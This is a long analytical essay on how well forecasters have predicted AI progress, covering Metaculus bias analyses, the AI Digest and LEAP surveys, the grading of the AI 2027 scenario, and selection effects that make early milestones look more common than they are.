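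Epoch AI found household robots two to ten times slower than people, but points out that a robot can work while its owner is out. Companies therefore have little reason to match a shop worker's pace, which the survey's laundry milestone requires. XYZ doubled its robot's speed by optimising its software and controls, which suggests that other companies could have made their robots faster if they had wanted to. To that extent, laundry resembles the abandoned games, and "not done" may again understate what is feasible.

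Most of the delays are measured in years. Laundry is almost five years past its median forecast and Tesla's robotaxis arrived about four and a half years late, while the three games are more than five years past theirs, if they are late at all. LEGO is either a few months or two years overdue, and the Millennium Prize forecast missed by about two months. Resistance to altered images on adversarial CIFAR-10 also improved more slowly than forecast, and Metaculus users overestimated growth in computing and in AI publications. Apart from the leaders' vaguer statements, the long delays are mostly in handling objects, putting cars on public roads and games that no longer interest laboratories, and none is in mathematics, where AI beat forecasts by the widest margins.

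## Metaculus questions on AI, taken together

Metaculus has hosted hundreds of questions about AI, most of them about less well-known milestones than winning olympiad gold or folding laundry, such as the next year's best score on an image-recognition test. Scoring the resolved questions as a group tests whether forecasters tend to expect too little or too much progress, without anyone selecting cases in hindsight. The most thorough test for such a bias, which covered 69 questions, showed none overall, because forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks roughly cancelled out their overestimates of growth in computing and publications.

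### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution, built from up to five bell-shaped curves, for a question about a number or a date. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines each person's latest forecast into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, and forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 36 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 148 times as much as the oldest.

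Until November 2024 the site also calculated a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to forecasters with better records and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, to correct for common biases. The two figures can differ a good deal on AI questions, so a claim about "Metaculus's accuracy" depends on which one the analyst used. Metaculus does not score a question if the facts remain unclear or its wording does not fit what happened, so the analyses cover only questions with clear outcomes.

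### How a test for bias works

For this test, the analyst first finds where each actual result fell in its forecast distribution. In early 2021, for example, Metaculus forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach by 14 June on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. They put half their probability between 57.32 and 57.61, with a median of 57.36. The actual score was 58.70, higher than 97% of the distribution, so its position is 97%. On measures where a lower number is better, the analyst reverses the position, so a high position always means more progress than expected.

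If the forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, the positions spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with about a tenth of the results in each tenth of their distributions. If forecasters usually expect too little progress, the positions bunch near 100%. If their ranges are too narrow, the positions bunch at both ends, even without any bias.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how evenly the results are spread. At each position, it compares the share of results at or below that position with the share expected from an even spread, and it takes the largest gap. A small gap is consistent with unbiased forecasts, but it can also arise when errors in opposite directions cancel out.

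### The 69 questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear outcomes. All 69 asked for a value on or around a fixed date. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested these for bias using the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed.

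Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions. In the published data, the largest gap from an even spread is about 13 percentage points, below the roughly 16 needed for significance at the 5% level. The average position was 44%, slightly on the side of expecting too much progress.

Dividing the questions by subject changes the picture. These figures are calculated from Prieto's data:

| Subject | Questions | Average position | Results above the 75th percentile | Results below the 25th percentile |
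|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63% | 15 | 7 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | 0 | 3 |
| Computing | 10 | 24% | 0 | 4 |
| Number of publications | 17 | 23% | 0 | 9 |

Prieto concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and publications. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference.

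Many of the benchmark errors were small in absolute terms. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, the median forecast for June 2021 was 83.34% and the result was 84.30%, a much smaller error than the one on MATH in 2022. The result still fell at the 96th percentile of the forecast distribution, because forecasters were almost certain that the record would not change. Prieto thought that on several questions they had anchored on the current record after months without a new result, even though the trend over several years made another improvement likely.

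The 32 benchmark questions also provide less evidence than 32 independent questions would, because they cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them at two or three dates. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% on all three of its dates, so the same lack of progress counts three times. Averaging the positions within each benchmark or index, then across all 13, gives 62%, with a standard error of about 8 points. That is too uncertain to rule out the 50% expected from unbiased forecasts.

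Much of the uncertainty comes from one video game, Montezuma's Revenge. Both of its results were at the bottom of the range available to forecasters, so their positions were 0%. Prieto noted that this made the figures somewhat artificial. Without the game, the average is 67% with a standard error of about 6 points, which is statistically significant. The evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark results is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming. Prieto put the probability that they did at about 80%.

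### Whether the other indicators measure AI progress

Together, the benchmark and non-benchmark results fit the common view that AI systems improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while their practical effects lag behind. Prieto doubted that the data could support this view, because it was unclear how some of the non-benchmark indicators related to AI progress.

Several computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. As far as Prieto could tell, these machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that AI training relies on. The two largest errors on computing questions were about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy. The median forecast for January 2022 was 68.8 points per dollar on a standard speed test, and the actual figure was 23.2. Prieto blamed pandemic shortages and demand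 from cryptocurrency miners, which raised prices but did not reduce the chips' performance.

Publication counts are also a doubtful measure, since over six months they may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The forecasters did no better over a full year, expecting 9,582 preprints on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, when researchers posted 8,066. They had assumed exponential growth would continue. But a field can advance quickly while the number of papers grows slowly, especially if companies keep more of their work private.

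Among the economic questions, the largest error was on the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in February 2023. The median forecast was 75% too high, partly because share prices in general had fallen in 2022. None of these errors shows that AI itself progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. The finding of "no bias overall" therefore depends on giving such questions the same weight as benchmark scores. The benchmark results are better evidence of what AI systems can do, and they suggest that forecasters were too cautious.

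### How accurate the forecasts were

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, for which higher is better. It compares the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual value, f(x), with the density of a flat distribution over the same range, u(x):

Log score = log₂(f(x) / u(x))

A forecast scores 0 if it does as well as a flat distribution, and each extra point means it gave the actual value twice the density. The 69 AI forecasts averaged 0.701, so they typically gave the actual value about 1.6 times the density of a flat distribution. Roughly 70% of them scored above 0. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions about numbers or dates was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the density of a flat distribution.

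The average of 0.701 is sensitive to a few extreme results. The two questions on graphics-chip prices scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average would be 0.93. Half of the total score comes from four benchmark questions on which the forecasts had a sharp peak at or near the right value.

The comparison with 2.17 also exaggerates how poor the AI forecasts were. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, whereas forecasters on most other Metaculus questions could keep updating until much nearer the event. Among the AI questions, however, Prieto found no relation between the score and the time from closing to resolution, which ranged from about four months to two years. The number of forecasters made no clear difference either, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

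A smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 had better results. Its forecasters were a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety specialists. Prieto examined 34 of these questions and found no bias. The 11 about numbers or dates averaged a score of 1.766, but 11 questions are too few to show whether the forecasters were better or the questions were easier.

### An earlier analysis that found the opposite bias

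In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions. He used the Community Prediction as it stood a quarter of the way through each question's life, to exclude forecasts made when the answer was almost known. Prieto describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

The evidence came mainly from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, there would be about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But AI questions are not independent, so the real chance was higher. Half of the questions also lasted 77 days or less, so the result may show only that developments rarely arrive within a few months.

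The forecasts on the 16 numerical questions showed no overall bias, with eight results above the forecast and eight below. However, only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were badly overconfident in both directions.

Counting only resolved questions can make AI seem to arrive further ahead of forecasts than it does. In Dillon's seven resolved questions about dates, six of the events came before their median dates, and forecasters had given five of them less than a 25% chance of happening so early. But Metaculus had asked 41 such questions, and most of the other 34 were about events that had not happened yet. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. The midpoints of their probability ranges imply that about seven of the 11 should have happened, but only four had.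 With the unresolved questions included, forecasters seemed, if anything, to have expected too much.

### The dispute over whether Metaculus beats chance

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, March 2023) called the Community Prediction on AI close to random. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Its score on all yes-or-no questions was 0.126.

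Grilo also looked for signs that a forecast could be trusted. On 33 AI questions, forecasts were less accurate when the probability had moved more than its final certainty justified. This was the only one of 17 measures to reach significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Even if the link is real, it probably does not show that updating makes forecasts worse, since people revise most on questions where surprising news keeps arriving.

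Metaculus replied with an analysis of 152 resolved questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about numbers or dates. It drew on four of the site's AI categories instead of one. For numbers and dates it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. The possible values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x, and o is the actual result, the score is:

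CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{o ≤ x} is 1 if the result was at most x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the result be at most x?" A lower score is better.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
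| 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that the Community Prediction's Brier score of 0.207 was better than it looked, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts score badly on uncertain questions. A calibrated forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 30% forecast and 0.25 for a 50% one. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

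Metaculus staff wrote the reply and had not released their code, but Grilo's next analysis largely agreed with them. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) compared the site's published scores with a simple rule based on how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved yes. On AI questions, the rule scored 0.248, the Community Prediction 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160 (lower is better). A score of 0.210 is equivalent to giving the correct answer a 54% chance every time, and 0.160 to giving it 60%. The forecasts were informative, but the Community Prediction was only slightly so on yes-or-no questions.

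Neither side in this dispute tested for bias, and a Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. For example, forecasters who give ten events a 60% chance each were too high if four happen, and those who give ten events a 40% chance each were too low if six happen, but both groups score 0.28.

The analyses also share many questions, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than if each had used its own. For example, Metaculus's 152 questions included the series that Open Philanthropy had commissioned.

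### Questions resolved since mid-2023

No published analysis of Metaculus AI questions resolved from 2024 to 2026 seems to match Prieto's in scope. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects 11 Metaculus analyses of how well AI systems forecast events compared with people, but these do not test whether people's forecasts of AI were too early or too late.

The earlier results can't replace the missing analysis. The last of the 69 questions closed in April 2021, and none concerned a date after February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. The benchmarks mostly tested image recognition and language modelling, and none involved mathematics contests or research problems. Even perfect calibration on these questions would not show that the same forecasters could have predicted AI reaching a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad.

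A set this small can also miss serious errors about rare events. Suppose forecasters gave a huge leap on a benchmark a 2% chance when the right figure was 10%. Across 13 independent benchmarks, there would still be about a 25% chance that no such leap occurred and the forecasts looked accurate. The questions with the longest horizons, more than six years, would test this better, but none had resolved by June 2023. Some must have come due since then, but nobody appears to have scored them as a group.

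Prieto thought that forecasters had probably become more optimistic after underestimating benchmark progress, and that AI progress might also slow down. Either change would make their past bias a poor guide to later forecasts. Metaculus responded by opening a question on whether its forecasters would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

The individual Metaculus questions that resolved later gave mixed results. AI won gold in informatics earlier than forecast, but no AI won a Codeforces contest in 2024, as forecasters had expected. These few questions were picked for their subjects, so they cannot replace a count of all the questions. A survey outside Metaculus had a different pattern of errors from Prieto's. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

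## Forecasts made since 2024

By the end of 2024, AI had beaten forecasts on MATH and MMLU and missed olympiad gold by one point. Forecasters who learned from this should have underestimated AI less often afterwards. Their forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right on the whole, but they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned, and the LEAP panel's experts badly underestimated AI on hard programming problems. The panel had also given AI only a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and AI helped solve one in 2026.

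### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter or its posts on X, and Epoch AI's analysis shows they were an unusual group. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round gave it an even chance by 2047. Three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad results from HLMI, such as human extinction, above 10%. Nearly three-quarters had worked on AI or studied it, mostly for five years or less.

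Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark related to AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches human experts.
- SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software issues.
- Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.
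- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

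Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only just. If the forecasts were unbiased and the benchmarks independent, four or more results would still be above the median about 19% of the time, so this is little evidence of bias. Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Fewer than two in five gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful respondents. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. By contrast, both of the first exam results in the Hypermind contest that began in 2021 fell outside the 90% ranges.

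The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median of the 275 later forecasts was about 10% above it. The overall median was accurate because it combined the two groups. The later forecasts may have been too high because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test. In Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, o3 scored closer to 18.7%.

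Two of the other results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would turn an accurate forecast into an underestimate. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters' starting score and the final one come from substantially different tests.

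The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents did not extrapolate from earlier scores, and many thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected higher scores than models achieved, because laboratories compete to do well on it and scores on other benchmarks have usually risen quickly from about 70%. Epoch AI considers this reasoning broadly sound. Together, the models it tested had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model solved more than 81%, and Epoch AI is unsure why.

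### Revenue, public concern and risk

The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents had given an 80% range that included it.

Outdated information explains part of this error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even this enthusiastic group expected.

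Respondents instead overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the result was 0.625%. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have therefore erred in both directions. On Prieto's ten Metaculus questions about economic indicators, forecasters expected slightly too much.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it had no result.

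A model could qualify for the higher rating on weapons by devising a new threat or by giving someone with basic scientific training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise a new threat, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second standard. These outcomes also depend on OpenAI's judgement, since the company decides its ratings.

### LEAP's short-term forecasts

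Most of LEAP's questions have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, but AI surpassed one of its forecasts for 2026 by about the start of that year. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute has confirmed that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

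However, a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher that at least one of several such models would. Luck could therefore explain some of the gap between forecast and result, but probably not all of it.

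A second forecast was nearly exceeded within three weeks. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI works without help, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. At 80% success, the record on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about 84% of the way from the April record to the experts' forecast.

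A simple trend line did better on another benchmark from the same institute, ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up. This was a few months before the central estimate and well within the range. "Caught up" here means that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which is easier to achieve than a proven tie.

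### The grading of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, rather than forecasting separate scores. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Events could therefore fall a little behind the scenario without showing that their forecasts were too early.

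In February 2026, the team calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. These are some of the predictions behind that figure:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
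| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The grades for two other measures depend on what the team compared. METR's task lengths were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by the team's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. It was 17%, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts, mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. This error in the scenario concerns its starting point more than its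 pace.

By August the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and it used 75% for its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the list. The score on SWE-bench Verified, one of the slowest items, had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount, so removing that item alone would have raised the average.

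The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its account of the start of the year. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened. The leading American company was also secure against organised cybercriminals, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the poll the team had chosen.

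In November the team concluded that events were ahead of the scenario on one important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. That is a surprise of at least 4.6 bits, slightly more than the ESPAI researchers' 4.2 bits for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem.

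This surprise rests on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A figure near 1.3 would have been much closer to the model's prediction. The estimate also does not contradict the 75% pace, because the August grading covered many other things, including revenue and public opinion.

If METR is right, AI Futures Project had earlier revised its views in the wrong direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median date then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, it moved to November 2027.

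### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of its median forecasts with the results so far.

The forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, made in mid-January 2026, listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had completed a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and probably made a simple visual novel. It had not organised a wedding or made a short film good enough for a festival. Whether it had written a paper fit for a top mathematics journal was debatable, because the theorems were good enough but the writing might not have been.

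The author concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but the number of milestones reached supports this only weakly. The forecast probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year. If the chances grew evenly, they imply about three by mid-August, when AI had achieved three or four. AI outpaced the forecasts most in mathematics. The author also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so a list of such tasks may exaggerate the general rate of progress.

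Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were also too low. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

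Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found actual revenue well behind this in mid-2026. Revenue growth still far exceeded the AI Digest median forecast.

### Why the benchmark forecasts improved

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the Hypermind forecasters had in 2021. Their task may have been easier because they looked only a year ahead, they may have known more about AI, or forecasters may have corrected a tendency to underestimate progress.

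Short-term forecasts have not been reliably accurate, although a year leaves less time for unexpected advances than the three years between the XPT and the 2025 olympiad. Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MATH after ten months, and LEAP's experts were wrong about hard programming problems almost immediately. Prieto also found no relation between accuracy and time to resolution on Metaculus.

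People who had seen o3's scores made more accurate forecasts for FrontierMath than people who answered a few weeks earlier, though both groups were forecasting almost equally far ahead. This is better evidence that information affects accuracy, but the groups were made up of different people, who may have differed in other ways.

Knowledge of the field probably helped too. Three named staff members of AI Futures Project placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Part of their success may therefore come from generally expecting fast progress, which helps only when progress is fast. Yet respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than the rest, so expecting fast progress does not by itself explain who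 did well.

People who know AI well can still make large forecasting errors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier expectation that models would handle easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as METR's figures. The actual ratio now seems to be about 20.

Showing that forecasters had corrected a bias would require comparing the same people's accuracy on similar questions over time. AI Digest could do this for anyone who answered both of its surveys. LEAP found that 264 panellists who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average estimates of AI's importance in 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But nobody can yet check whether the higher estimates are more accurate, and in the same spring survey the panel made the task-length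 forecast that Mythos Preview almost matched within three weeks.

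## Why early arrivals are noticed more than late ones

In nearly all of the best-known comparisons of AI milestones with forecasts, such as olympiad gold, the MATH scores of 2022 and the Riemann hypothesis, AI arrived earlier than forecast. Even accurate forecasts could leave the impression that AI usually arrives early, because early arrivals are easier to notice, count and retell than late ones. Other effects hide early arrivals. Lists of questions written in advance suggest that selection explains much of the impression that AI constantly surprises forecasters, but it does not explain the low probabilities they gave to several results in mathematics and language.

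### Early events resolve first

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median of 10 years, and suppose they are right. If a milestone has the same chance h of arriving in every year, half of them must still be outstanding after 10 years, so (1 − h)^10 = 0.5 and h is about 6.7%. The expected number of arrivals after t years is:

100 × (1 − 0.5^(t/10))

Suppose forecasters gave well-calibrated median dates for 100 milestones, and about 24 were complete after four years. All 24 came before their median dates, by about eight years on average, and none of the other 76 can count as late yet. Anyone who looked only at the completed milestones would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had set their dates too late. Even after 20 years, 50 of the 75 completed milestones would have come early.

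At four years, the share of completed milestones that came early is 100% however good or bad the forecasts were. Only the number of arrivals distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones:

| True median | Expected arrivals after 4 years | Share of arrivals that came early |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (forecasts too late) | 43 | 100% |
| 10 years (forecasts correct) | 24 | 100% |
| 20 years (forecasts too early) | 13 | 100% |

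The right test is therefore to compare the number of arrivals with the 24 expected. If the milestones are independent, the number would fall between about 16 and 33 by chance in 19 cases out of 20, so 13 or 43 would be good evidence of bias.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each of 100,000 events would happen by its deadline. Whenever Lehmann checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. Earthquake forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey put the 30-year chance of a major earthquake in one part of California below 10%, and one struck there in 2019. Counting only the earthquakes so far would make the survey's probabilities look too low, but nobody can score its forecasts fairly until 2038.

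Lehmann also measured the effect on Metaculus, using 2,018 yes-or-no questions on all subjects that had outcomes by August 2024. In 35 of them, the event had already happened but the deadline had not yet passed. They were only 1.7% of the sample, but including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann's remedy is to leave a question out until its deadline has passed, even if the answer is already known. Better still, forecasters can give a probability for each year, which allows a fair check at any time.

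The shift is only 1.47 points because most Metaculus questions have near deadlines. The effect is larger for AI milestones with deadlines decades away. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), six of the seven AI date questions with outcomes had resolved earlier than forecasters expected, but across all 41 AI date questions, fewer events had happened than they expected.

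Some of the most striking recent cases have the same flaw. The LEAP panel gave probabilities for AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. If AI had not done so in 2026, all three forecasts would be open and nobody would be scoring them. The 2027 forecast was still poor, but a fair verdict on the panel has to include its other long-range questions, on which nothing has happened yet.

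The XPT's olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so the Forecasting Research Institute would not have included it in the 38 questions it scored without the 2025 result. The other three AI questions asked for a score on a set date. On those three, superforecasters gave an average probability of 12.2% to what happened and domain experts gave 30.0%, compared with 9.7% and 24.6% on all four. This selection effect therefore accounts for only a little of the XPT's error on AI. It doesn't affect the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who fixed their 2025 deadline in advance.

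### People retell surprises

Journalists can report an early arrival when it happens, but there is usually no event to report when a milestone is late. The 2016 researchers' median date for folding laundry passed at the start of 2022 without any news. When Michigan Public covered the SpeedFolding robot that October, its story was about the robot's speed record. Musk's robotaxi forecast is an exception because he is famous and had publicly named a year.

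Correct forecasts that an event would not happen attract even less attention. Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of an AI winning a Codeforces contest in 2024 and a 1% chance of an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by July 2025. Both probabilities were lower than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave for olympiad gold, and neither event happened.

Selective retelling can make early results seem much more common than they are. Suppose 100 forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so ten results fall in the earliest tenth of their forecast distributions. If commentators retell all ten of those and one in ten of the rest, more than half of the results people hear about (10 out of 19) will be large early surprises.

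Accounts of Steinhardt's Hypermind contest have lost detail in this way. The contest covered four benchmarks, and progress on one of them, resistance to altered images, was slower than forecast. Planned Obsolescence retold only the results for MATH and MMLU, which was reasonable because its subject was language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) then described a contest about "two challenging benchmarks" to support a broader claim that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". It adds that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023. Hypermind's forecasters did, but the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated the MATH score.

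Researchers' recollections have a similar problem. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate committee that ChatGPT's "giant leap" had surprised him and many others. These statements are good evidence that some well-informed people were surprised, but they cannot show how common the surprise was, because researchers who had expected something like ChatGPT had less reason to comment on it. Planned Obsolescence treats the quotations as anecdotes and gives more weight to contests and surveys.

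### Questions favour tests that laboratories train for

A forecasting question needs a clear outcome, so question writers often choose benchmarks with published scores. Laboratories like these benchmarks too, because they can train models on answers that a computer can mark. Question writers therefore tend to pick the kinds of task on which AI improves fastest. Telephone banking has no standard public test. It was on the 2016 list only because ESPAI described its tasks in words, and nobody can yet say whether AI has achieved it.

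Scores can also rise faster than ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, gives several examples. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. GPT-4's score also settled the 2023 forecasts for MMLU. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public chatbot ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but this became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

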